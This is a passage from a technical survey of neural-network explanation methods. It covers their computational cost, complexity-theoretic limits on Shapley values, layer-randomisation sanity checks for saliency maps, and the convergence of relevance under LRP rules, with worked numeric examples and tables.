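| Gradient times input | 0.63 s | 0.80 s | 1.9 hours |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 s | 1.35 s | 2.9 hours |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 s | 9.05 s | 20 hours |
| ReAGent | 17.50 s | 18.70 s | 53 hours |
| Value zeroing | 45.20 s | 47.80 s | 138 hours |

The number of forward and backward passes explains most of the differences in this table. Reading off attention weights takes one forward pass, so a forward pass on Llama takes about 0.31 seconds. Gradient times input takes twice as long, which suggests that the backward pass took about as long as the forward pass here, rather than twice as long. Sixteen steps of integrated gradients would take 10 seconds if run one after another, and batching reduced this to 6.45 seconds.

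Value zeroing sets the representation of one token at a time to zero and measures the effect. In another of the study's tests, random scores between 0 and 1 kept an average of 80 words per review, which suggests that the reviews average about 160 words. At 0.31 seconds per word, a review of that length would take about 50 seconds, close to the measured 45.2. The time would grow faster than document length, because longer documents need more passes and each pass takes longer.

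Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. On Llama, it took hardly longer than a forward pass, as one would expect if its backward pass covers only a few of the deepest layers. They choose the number of layers, from 1 to 32, separately for each dataset and model, so the measured time applies only to the number chosen.

The settings also differ in accuracy. ReAGent, which uses a second language model to propose replacement words, ran with fewer trials because the full version was too slow. Integrated gradients with 50 steps instead of 16 would take about 20 seconds, longer than the reduced ReAGent. The order of the slower methods therefore depends partly on the settings, but the 72-fold gap between gradient times input and value zeroing is too large for a change of settings to reverse.

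### Explainers trained once and reused

An amortised explainer is a second network that learns to produce explanation maps directly. Training it takes a lot of computation, but each map then takes a single pass through the explainer. Schinagl and colleagues trained one for the image classifier ViT-B/16 in about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. It learned to rank image regions so that removing the top-ranked ones lowers the classifier's score quickly and restoring them raises it quickly.

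The break-even point is the number of maps after which the explainer has saved as much time as its training took:

break-even = training time / (other method's time per map − explainer's time per map)

Schinagl and colleagues report the break-even point for three perturbation methods designed for vision transformers: MDA, TIS and ViT-CX. Against MDA, for example, it is 16,200 seconds divided by (13.645 − 0.016) seconds per map, or about 1,190 maps. This calculation uses the wall-clock time of 4.5 hours. Someone who pays for each GPU has to count 18 GPU-hours instead, which makes every break-even point four times as high. The table includes the GPU-hour calculation and two faster methods that the paper timed.

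| Compared with | Time per map | Break-even by the clock | Break-even in GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 13.645 s | 1,190 maps | 4,750 maps |
| TIS | 1.167 s | 14,070 maps | 56,300 maps |
| ViT-CX | 0.860 s | 19,190 maps | 76,800 maps |
| Integrated gradients | 0.251 s | 68,900 maps | 275,700 maps |
| Grad-CAM | 0.014 s | never | never |

For a stability test with 11,000 maps, training the explainer would save computing time only compared with MDA. This calculation is approximate because the training and the timing used different GPUs. Training for only about 2 hours roughly halves the number of maps needed to break even, but slightly reduces quality.

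Once trained, the explainer receives only the image and the class and doesn't run the classifier, so changing the classifier, in a deep layer or a shallow one, doesn't by itself change the maps. Schinagl and colleagues demonstrated this by retraining the classifier on images in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle. The classifier learned to rely on the circle, but the existing explainer still highlighted the usual features of sunglasses. The circle appeared in the maps only after a few refinement steps, which adjust the explainer for one image using gradients from the retrained classifier. Three such steps raise the time per map from 0.016 to 0.547 seconds, more than integrated gradients takes. Without refinement, the explainer needs retraining whenever the classifier changes, and each retraining restarts the break-even count.

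Rawal and colleagues avoid running the network even when training their explanation method, Rule of Thumb. They fit one additive model to predictions the network has already made, hiding random features during training so that the model learns to predict from partial information. They calculate that, once fitted, it could produce 13 million explanations in the time SHAP takes to produce one more explanation of an open language model. However, Rule of Thumb estimates how much knowing a feature helps to predict the output, whereas SHAP estimates how the output changes when the feature changes. In one of their examples, a patient's age lowers the predicted risk of diabetes according to Rule of Thumb and raises it according to SHAP. So Rule of Thumb's speed does not justify using it instead of SHAP to find out what the network would do with a different input.

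### What complexity theory says about depth

Because pass counts only describe known methods, researchers use complexity theory to study whether any method could be fast. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, did this for classifiers with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. They compared ReLU networks with single-layer perceptrons and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees.

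| Question about one prediction | Perceptron | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do some k features guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many settings of the rest give a "yes"? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

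"Polynomial" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one in polynomial time in every case, and most researchers believe no such method exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking an answer can take a very long time. #P-complete problems are the counting counterparts of NP-complete ones.

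These classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already this hard for ReLU networks with only a few layers. To find a difference, Barceló and colleagues treat k, the number of features to change, as a small number and study how the difficulty grows with the rest of the problem, using a hierarchy of complexity classes called W(Maj). They prove that for networks with 3t + 3 layers, where t is any positive integer, the first question in the table is at least as hard as level t of the hierarchy and no harder than level 3t + 7. With 6 layers, the question is no harder than level 10, and with 36 layers it is at least as hard as level 11. If every level is strictly harder than the one below, as researchers assume but have not proved, the question is harder for 36 layers than for 6.

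The proof also requires the weights to have few digits, and it doesn't separate networks of similar depth, such as 6 and 12 layers. It applies only to the question about changing features. For Shapley values, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) finds that removing layers does not help in the worst case. In binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, exact Shapley values are already intractable with one hidden layer. They can be computed in polynomial time if the width is fixed, but the exponent can grow with the width, so this helps little with wide networks. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that a common version of SHAP is also NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time.

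These results imply that no program can compute exact Shapley values quickly for every deep network, unless the standard assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. If a supplier offers fast Shapley values for every network, the program must either approximate them or sometimes take very long.

But we can infer little about one particular network from worst-case hardness, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. Small problems can still be solved by trying every option. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 166,750 ways to change up to three of them, and trying them all takes about 28 minutes at 10 ms per forward pass. Useful approximation is also possible. By the formula in the previous section, 738 random settings are enough to estimate the share of all settings that give a "yes" to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, for a network of any depth. A small relative error remains hard to achieve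 for ReLU networks, because if one setting in a billion gives a "yes", random sampling will almost certainly miss it.

Exact answers can also be feasible to compute for easy networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a feature's Shapley value and tightens them step by step. It starts with all subsets of the other features in one group and bounds how much adding the feature to any of them can change the output. It then splits the group in two, according to whether a subset contains some other feature, bounds each part, and combines the bounds using the total Shapley weight of each part.

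In the ReLU example, x1 adds between 0 and 2 to the output, so its Shapley value lies between 0 and 2. After one split, x1 adds exactly 0 without x2 and exactly 2 with it. Each case has weight ½, so the value is 1. For a linear model the first bounds are exact, and for a ReLU network the splitting can stop once each group lies within one linear piece of the function. Boetius and colleagues report that this handles search spaces orders of magnitude larger than earlier exact methods. The method also provides correct values for checking sampling methods on problems where trying every subset would take too long. On an unfavourable network, the splitting continues until every subset is in its own group, so a user should set a time limit and report the bounds reached by then.

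## Testing depth by replacing trained layers with random ones

If an explanation map reflects what the deeper layers have learned, it should change when random numbers replace those layers' trained weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to build the best-known test of depth-sensitivity. The test is easy to program, but the result depends on how the tester scales and compares the maps, and a map of pure noise also passes.

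### The procedure

1. Choose an image and a class, and compute the map for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, drawn from a distribution like the one that starts training.
3. Compute the map again for the same image and the same class, even if the network now predicts another class.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
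6. Plot the similarity, averaged over many images, against the number of randomised layers.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also ran an independent version, which restores the trained weights after each step so that only one layer is random at a time. In both versions, the most informative step for depth-sensitivity is when only the last layer is random. The shallower layers compute what they did before, so any change in the map comes from the last layer. At the end of a cascade, the change may come entirely from the shallow layers.

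In their largest experiment, Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 blocks. They used four measures of similarity: Spearman's rank correlation with and without the signs of the scores, SSIM, and a correlation between summaries of each map's edge directions. To calibrate low values, they compared gradient maps with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. This calibration suits grainy maps, but two unrelated smooth maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, can resemble each other much more than a gradient map resembles noise.

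A related test shuffles the training labels instead of the weights. The tester trains a second network until it has memorised the shuffled labels (to more than 95% accuracy in this study) and compares its maps with those of the normal network. This takes a whole training run and is a poor way to measure depth-sensitivity, because training changes every layer.

### Which methods changed and which did not

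| Method | Effect of the cascade | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes, even with all weights random | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs of the scores change | Depends on the measure |

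Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so it has the same failure. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its guided backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on other networks and again found that guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient.

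Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it appears in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed near the top of the plot, as did the SSIM of the two methods that failed. Its pass is therefore based on the other measures and on how the maps look.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, a classical image tool that involves no network. They also show how a network with random weights can draw edges. Take a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter w at every position, passes each result through a ReLU, and adds everything up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

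∂f/∂x_ij = Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl

where k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. In an evenly coloured area, neighbouring units are all in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge some units are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The outline of an object can thus appear in the map although the filter has learned nothing.

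### Choices that change the verdict

**Signed or absolute scores.** Suppose an image has four pixels with values (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1). If the trained network's gradient is (1, −1.5, 2, −2), gradient times input gives (0.1, −0.3, 1, −2). A random gradient of (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives (−0.1, −0.2, 0.5, 1). The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if we take absolute values and −0.2 if we keep the signs. Brighter pixels have larger absolute scores in both maps, so the rankings differ only because of the signs.

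For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high, while that of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The tester should keep the sign because it distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise trace the similarity to the multiplication by the input, and found that conclusions about images do not carry over directly to text.

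**Normalisation.** Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute score. If that score rises from 1 to 5, every other score in the scaled map becomes five times smaller. Binder and colleagues divided by the root mean square of the scores, which a single score among 150,528 barely affects. They rejected the standard deviation because it measures distance from the average score, while "no contribution" corresponds to a score of zero.

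After this scaling, the mean squared difference between two maps is 0 for identical maps and 2 for unrelated maps whose scores average zero. Unrelated maps with only positive scores differ by less than 2. If their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the expected difference is 0.5. A method that gives only positive scores can therefore look insensitive even when its maps are unrelated.

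Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found a case in which SSIM, a similarity measure, was misleadingly high. When they randomised Faster R-CNN, a network that locates objects in images, the guided backpropagation map turned into a checkerboard. The pattern had shifted across the image, but SSIM was still high because the maps shared a grid.

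Randomising layers from the input upward, or all at once, usually disturbs the network more than starting at the output. This makes large changes in the explanation easier to obtain, but they don't show that the explanation depends on the deeper layers. An explanation that used only the first layer's weights would change completely under either procedure. To test depth-sensitivity, the tester has to start at the output or randomise single deep layers.

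In a photograph of one object against a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the object, because there is little else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore changed the task in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, the new images combined several objects or parts of objects, which controls where the relevant features are. Guided backpropagation passed the test with these images.

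The object detector study itself compared four methods (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each) on three detectors. The researchers judged by eye how the maps changed and gave each combination a score:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation, plain and smoothed | Integrated gradients, plain and smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
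| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

They conclude that the result depends more on the network than on the explanation method. This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two methods are identical on that network. The scores are also based on only 15 detections per combination. They say in the text that all the methods pass, but in a caption that Faster R-CNN fails. Both statements are defensible because the test has no agreed threshold.

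### Why noise gets the best score

A tester who ranks methods by how far their maps change will put a random map first. Binder and colleagues prove this for SSIM, which multiplies a term for the two maps' average scores (μ1 and μ2) by a term for their variances (σ1² and σ2²), their covariance (σ12) and a small constant (c2). The theorem considers maps with fixed averages whose covariance is zero or positive. Among these, the expected absolute value of SSIM is smallest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

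c2 / (σ1² + σ2² + c2)

The covariance appears only in the factor 2·σ12 + c2, which equals c2 when σ12 = 0. The ratio of the factors that contain the averages is at most 1, because 2·μ1·μ2 never exceeds μ1² + μ2². For maps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual c2 is 0.0009. If the scores in both maps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01.

Independent noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it reaches this minimum without containing any information about the network. Binder and colleagues also prove that Spearman's correlation and the scaled squared difference have the same weakness. In their experiments, the squared difference for the gradient and integrated gradients came close to 2, the value for unrelated noise, which suggests that the problem occurs in practice. The gradients of deep ReLU networks can resemble noise even before anyone randomises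 a layer, so noise may explain part of these two methods' good results.

A control helps to separate the effect of randomising the weights from the explanation's sensitivity to small changes in the input. The tester adds a little noise to the image, explains it with the trained network, and compares the result with the original map. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 in this control and 0.1 after randomising the last layer. The change then comes from the weights. If the similarity in the control is only 0.15, the 0.1 is uninformative, because a little noise is already enough to change the map almost completely.

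### Why a faithful map may partly survive

Binder and colleagues also argue that some similarity after randomisation is correct. They split the network into an untouched part φ, which contains the shallower layers, and a randomised part g on top of it:

f(x) = g(φ(x))

If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, f can't respond to it either, whatever weights g has. A faithful map therefore gives that pixel a score of zero both before and after g is randomised. In an experiment on VGG-16, the researchers randomised everything above layer 12 and computed maps with a mixture of LRP rules. A lake's surface and an area of grass were still irrelevant in the maps, and the outline of a fish and the features of a face were still visible.

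Large activations are another reason. Suppose a unit with random weights receives two groups of activations, and every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most

½ − (1/π)·arctan(K / √(n_weak / n_strong))

where n_weak and n_strong are the sizes of the groups. The formula assumes that the weights come from a normal distribution with an average of zero. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, the probability is about 3%. With nine times as many weak activations, it is about 9%. Areas with large activations in the last trained layer therefore tend to dominate the map after randomisation too.

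The theorem covers a single unit, and the evidence that it extends to whole networks is experimental. It also has little bearing on the signs of scores. A strong activation multiplied by a random weight is as likely to count against the class as for it. This is another reason to compare signed scores, since a strong score may legitimately stay in the same place after randomization but should not keep its sign.

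Skip connections preserve even more. If the input that skips a layer contributes 1.0 to a later value and the layer's weighted part contributes 0.1, changing the weighted part to −0.1 lowers the total only from 1.1 to 0.9. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original ones, and the LRP map hardly changed. The part of the map that came through the randomised weights changed strongly, but the part that came through the skip connection stayed almost the same.

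This should not count against LRP, because the network's output had not changed much. The tester should plot the correlation between the old and new class scores next to the similarity of the maps, so that a map is not counted as failing for staying the same when the class scores also stayed the same.

This defence has a limit, because no skip connection bypasses the final layer of a standard residual network. Replacing that layer's weights with random ones makes all the class scores random. Afterwards, a faithful map may still leave irrelevant pixels at zero and emphasise areas with strong activations, but a signed map that is almost identical to the original cannot be explaining the class score.

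### The conflict with occlusion tests

The objections above arose because two kinds of test contradicted each other. Binder and colleagues explained 1,000 ImageNet images with each method and took the 30 regions with the highest average scores. They replaced these regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. If a map marks the regions the network relies on, the confidence should fall quickly.

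Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test, however, these three gradient methods had done better than guided backpropagation, so the two results cannot both be rankings by overall quality.

The occlusion test has the advantage of examining the trained network that people will use. A network with random upper layers makes no sensible predictions, and Binder and colleagues find it unclear which practical question someone could answer with its maps. They concede that occlusion is imperfect too, because it produces unnatural images and the result depends on how the tester fills the occluded area.

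Another weakness matters more for guided backpropagation. Blurring clear sky changes almost nothing, while blurring fur or feathers removes a lot, so a map that marks detailed areas will do well for most photographs even if it contains no information about the network's decision. An edge detector would have shown how large this advantage is, but the comparison did not include one. The occlusion result is therefore good evidence that guided backpropagation finds areas that matter to the network, but not that its maps reflect the deeper layers.

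### Two proposed repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed two new versions of the test. The first, Smooth MPRT (MPRT stands for model parameter randomisation test), reduces the noise before comparing the maps. Like SmoothGrad, it averages the maps of N noisy copies of the image. The tester does this with the trained and the randomised network and compares the two averages:

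similarity( (1/N)·Σ_i E(x_i), (1/N)·Σ_i Ê(x_i) )

where x_i is a noisy copy and Ê is the explanation after randomisation. Results levelled off at about 50 copies.

Averaging clearly raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad, so they looked less sensitive to the weights than before. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺-rule hardly changed. This confirms that noise had exaggerated the sensitivity of the gradient methods, though only to a limited extent. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so about nine tenths of it remained.

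The averaging takes a lot of computation. A cascade over 17 blocks needs 18 maps per image, which take 27 seconds with 50-step integrated gradients at 10 ms per unit of computation. With 50 noisy copies, they take more than 22 minutes. Averaging also changes the method being tested, so someone who will use the plain gradient learns about SmoothGrad instead.

Efficient MPRT needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one after complete randomisation. It does not compare them pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map has become:

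rise = (ξ(Ê) − ξ(E)) / ξ(E), with ξ = −Σ_b p_b·log(p_b)

To find ξ, the program sorts the scores of one map into bins, and p_b is the share of scores in bin b. If 90 of 100 pixels fall into one bin near zero and 10 into another, ξ is 0.33. If the random network's scores spread evenly over ten bins, ξ is 2.30, a relative rise of about 6. An explanation that is pure noise for both the trained and the random network has a rise of about zero, so noise no longer gets the best score.

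But ξ does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moves the highlighted area from a dog to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the rise is zero, just as if the map had not changed. And because the test randomises every layer, a good result may come entirely from the shallow ones. Efficient MPRT can therefore show whether an explanation depends on training in general, but it does not test depth-sensitivity.

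The new versions rank the methods differently from the original test. Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all the networks and datasets. Random scores mostly ranked near the bottom, as they should, but in some settings LRP with the ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked just below them.

Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable the tests are. A reliable test gives nearly the same results after a tiny change to the images or weights, and clearly different results after a disruptive one. A perfectly reliable test scores 1. Each row of the table averages their results over four groups of explanation methods and two settings.

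| Networks and data | Original test | Smooth MPRT | Efficient MPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, digits and clothing | 0.600 | 0.614 | 0.668 |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.623 | 0.635 | 0.625 |

At least one repaired version of the test outperformed the original in all 16 combinations of setting and method group. But on ImageNet the average gains were only 0.012 and 0.002, smaller than the typical variation of about 0.05 between repeated runs. Efficient MPRT was clearly more reliable only on the small LeNet networks.

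All the methods' explanations changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so Hedström and colleagues count every method as passing a yes-or-no test, including guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged a failure. The missing threshold and the choice of layers again explain the disagreement.

### Results from 2026

Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, applied complete randomisation to a small vision transformer with about 250,000 weights, trained on medical images. The network has a structural explanation because it computes evidence for each class in each of 196 image patches and averages that evidence to get the class score. Softmax then turns the evidence into a map by making all values positive and scaling them to sum to 1. Angelakis compared this map with five post-hoc methods, using 28 images per method. Two of the five, the rollout methods, trace the transformer's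 attention weights through its layers.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Shared top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in patch evidence | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted to patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

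Judged by cosine similarity, the built-in explanation hardly depends on the weights. Judged by the other two measures, almost nothing of the original map is left, since two unrelated maps share about 0.10 of their top patches. The cosine is high because all the scores are positive and similar in size. If the scores of two unrelated positive maps vary around their average by a proportion v, the expected cosine is

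1 / (1 + v²)

A variation of only 20% gives 0.96. Subtracting each map's average score before computing the cosine removes this effect.

A tester using the cosine alone would have rejected an explanation that comes directly from the network's computation. Angelakis warns against this, but also describes integrated gradients as the most sensitive method by every measure in the audit. In the table, however, integrated gradients had the lowest cosine but the second-highest share of common top patches. A negative correlation such as −0.163 is not a better result than 0, because −1 would mean that the two maps are exact opposites and therefore closely related.

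*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared 11 networks of different sizes on localisation, the share of a map's top pixels that lie inside an area marked by people, such as the animal in a pet photograph. Larger networks did not consistently score higher. The largest network was best in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons across sizes.

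They also ran a randomisation test on some of the networks with the pet photographs. They replaced the weights of ten randomly chosen layers with random ones and measured the change in the map as 1 minus the absolute correlation. The table shows this change and the localisation result for two methods.

| Network | Change, gradient | Change, Grad-CAM | Localisation, gradient | Localisation, Grad-CAM |
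|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.619 | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.575 | 0.345 | 0.411 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.729 | 0.534 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.740 | 0.570 | 0.356 | 0.368 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.848 | 0.593 | 0.331 | 0.373 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.904 | 0.367 | 0.458 |

The gradient changed more in the larger networks, and most of all in the pretrained one. Cedro and Chlebus interpret this as a stronger dependence on the learned weights. But noisier gradients would produce the same result, and pure noise would also get the value of 0.998. The networks are also hard to compare, because ten layers are about half of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of ResNet-101. Because the ten layers could be anywhere in the network, the test doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

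Of the five methods in the study, Grad-CAM changed least in all six of these networks, yet it had the best localisation in every one. If a larger change meant a better explanation, one would expect the gradient to locate the animals better than Grad-CAM, but it did not. Good localisation does not show that an explanation is faithful, since a network may rely on the background. A random map would also score about 0.30 for localisation here, because the animals fill 30% of the average photograph.

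### What a failure or a pass justifies

A failure is strong evidence if the last layer was random, the class scores changed, and the signed maps stayed almost identical by several measures. In that case, the map cannot show anything that depends on the randomised layer, such as why the network chose "cat" over "dog" or whether retraining that layer has removed a fault. It may still show which shapes the shallower layers respond to. The result applies only to the method tested, with its exact rules, on the network tested, so guided backpropagation's failure on Inception v3 is not a reason to reject it on EfficientDet-D0.

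A pass shows only that the method is not completely insensitive to the randomised layers, and Binder and colleagues recommend treating the result as a simple yes or no. Two methods that both pass should not be ranked by how far their maps changed, because the one whose maps changed more may simply be noisier.

Developers can also add a step that makes a method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for gradient times input and LRP by comparing each pixel's scores across all classes and setting the scores of irrelevant pixels to zero. The comparison depends on the last layer, so randomising that layer changes which pixels remain. The added step may improve the explanation if the user wants to know what distinguishes one class from the others. It also needs a backward pass for each class, which takes about 20 seconds for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet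 at 10 ms per unit. But passing the test shows only that the added step depends on the last layer, and the scores of the remaining pixels may be as unfaithful as before.

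## Tracing whether information from deeper layers survives the backward pass

Randomising the last layer can show that an explanation map does not depend on that layer, but not why. Sixt and colleagues found that this can happen because methods that pass back only positive relevance make the relevance for different classes more alike at every layer, until it differs in little more than its total amount. A tester can measure this convergence on the trained network without changing any weights.

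### Relevance as a chain of matrices

Under the z⁺-rule of LRP, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions on the forward pass. The shares for layer l form a matrix Z_l, with one column for each unit that sends relevance. No entry is negative, and each column adds up to 1. The map at the input is

r_0 = Z_1·Z_2·…·Z_n·r_n

where r_n contains the value of the chosen logit and a zero for every other class. The map for "cat" is therefore the "cat" column of the whole product, multiplied by the "cat" logit. If the "cat" and "dog" columns point in the same direction, the two maps differ only in scale, and that difference disappears when a program rescales them for display.

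Take a network in which every layer has two units and the same matrix:

Z = [[0.7, 0.4], [0.3, 0.6]]

The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second. The second unit sends 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. The table shows how the two columns of the product change as layers are added. The table's last column gives the result with −0.4 in place of 0.4.

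| Layers | Columns of the product | Cosine between them | Cosine with −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) and (0.400, 0.600) | 0.838 | −0.18 |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) and (0.520, 0.480) | 0.984 | −0.32 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433) | 0.9999 | −0.16 |

Suppose the logits are 8 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". After four layers the maps are (4.60, 3.40) and (2.83, 2.17), so the first feature gets 57.5% of the relevance for "cat" and 56.7% for "dog". Each further layer multiplies the difference between the columns by 0.3. After 14 layers the difference is about 0.00000005, roughly the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers that most programs use.

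With −0.4, the columns keep turning and never line up. But a few negative entries don't always prevent the columns from lining up. If 0.3 also becomes −0.3, the cosines are −0.838, −0.984 and −0.9999. The columns end up pointing in opposite directions, so the choice of class can change only the scale and sign of the map.

### The theorem and its conditions

A matrix has rank 1 if all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. It can be written as C = c·γᵀ, where γ lists the multiples. Multiplying C by any vector v gives c·(γᵀv), which is c times a number. Sixt and colleagues prove that the product of an infinite sequence of matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix under three conditions:

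1. No matrix has a negative entry or a column of zeros, and the matrices do not grow in size without limit.
2. The matrices approach a limit as the sequence goes on.
3. This limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

The proof can be understood geometrically. The columns of the first matrix contain no negative numbers, so they all lie in one corner of the space and span a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix replaces each column with a weighted sum of the old ones, with no negative weights. Every new column therefore lies inside the old cone, and the widest angle between columns cannot grow. The third condition ensures that this angle keeps shrinking until the cone narrows to a single direction. Because the cone narrows as the product includes deeper layers, the deepest layers have the least influence on the map.

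Two non-negative columns are at right angles only if the two units send relevance to separate units. This happens in a convolution with a 1 by 1 kernel, where units at different positions in the image have no inputs in common, but not in the dense layers of an ordinary network, where every unit is connected to every unit below. With a 1 by 1 kernel, relevance therefore converges separately at each position. Larger kernels overlap, so relevance also converges across the image, but more slowly than in dense layers.

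The theorem concerns infinite products and gives no rate of convergence, while VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast and reached a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications. Setting half the entries to zero slowed convergence only slightly. Chains that included negative entries with a small enough weight also converged, although the theorem does not cover them.

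### Measuring the convergence

For a real network, Sixt and colleagues devised a measure called cosine similarity convergence (CSC):

1. Run a forward pass on an image and keep the activations.
2. Choose a starting layer, usually the last, and replace its relevance with a vector v_1 of random numbers from a normal distribution.
3. Pass this relevance back to the input with the method's own rules, and record the relevance at every layer.
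4. Do the same with a second random vector v_2.
5. At each layer, compute the cosine between the two results. In a convolutional layer, do this separately for each position.
6. Take the median over positions, images and random vectors, and plot it against the layer.

The two results remain different if the information survives. If the chain has converged, both are multiples of the same vector c and their cosine is 1 or −1, so the tester should take the absolute value. The plot also shows where the information is lost, which comparing finished maps does not.

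The measurement takes little computation. With five random vectors, each image needs one forward pass and five backward passes. If a forward pass counts as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two, the total is 11 units per image, or about 22 seconds for 200 images at 10 ms per unit. The alternative is to compute the whole matrix product and check how close it is to rank 1. For VGG-16, the product from the input to the first dense layer would be a 150,528 by 25,088 matrix, which takes up about 15 GB per image.

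The cosine is reliable back to the first convolutional layer but not at the input, which has only three colour channels. Two unrelated random vectors have an average absolute cosine of 0.5 if they have three entries, but only about 0.10 if they have 64. A more important limitation is that a cosine computed position by position does not measure how much relevance each position receives. It can be 1 everywhere even if the deeper layers move relevance from one side of the image to the other. A tester should therefore also compute one cosine for the relevance of the whole layer.

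### Which methods converged

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, and a network with four convolutional and two dense layers on the small CIFAR-10 images. For each network, they used 200 images and five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths through the network.

Several of the methods are variants of LRP. The αβ-rule multiplies positive contributions by α and negative contributions by β, where α − β = 1. It becomes the z⁺-rule when α = 1 and β = 0. LRP-z, the basic rule, keeps all contributions with their signs and equals gradient times input on ReLU networks.

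| Method | Treatment of negative values | Cosine similarity convergence |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule (α = 1, β = 0) | Drops them | At least 0.99, and among the fastest |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 | Keeps them at half the weight of positive ones | At least 0.99 |
| αβ-rule, α = 5 | Keeps them at nearly the same weight | Considerable on ResNet-50, weaker on VGG-16 |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolutional network | Set them to zero at every ReLU | At least 0.99 |
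| PatternAttribution | Multiplies the weights by signal patterns estimated from data | At least 0.99, but more slowly |
| DeepLIFT | Lets positive and negative relevance influence each other | No convergence |
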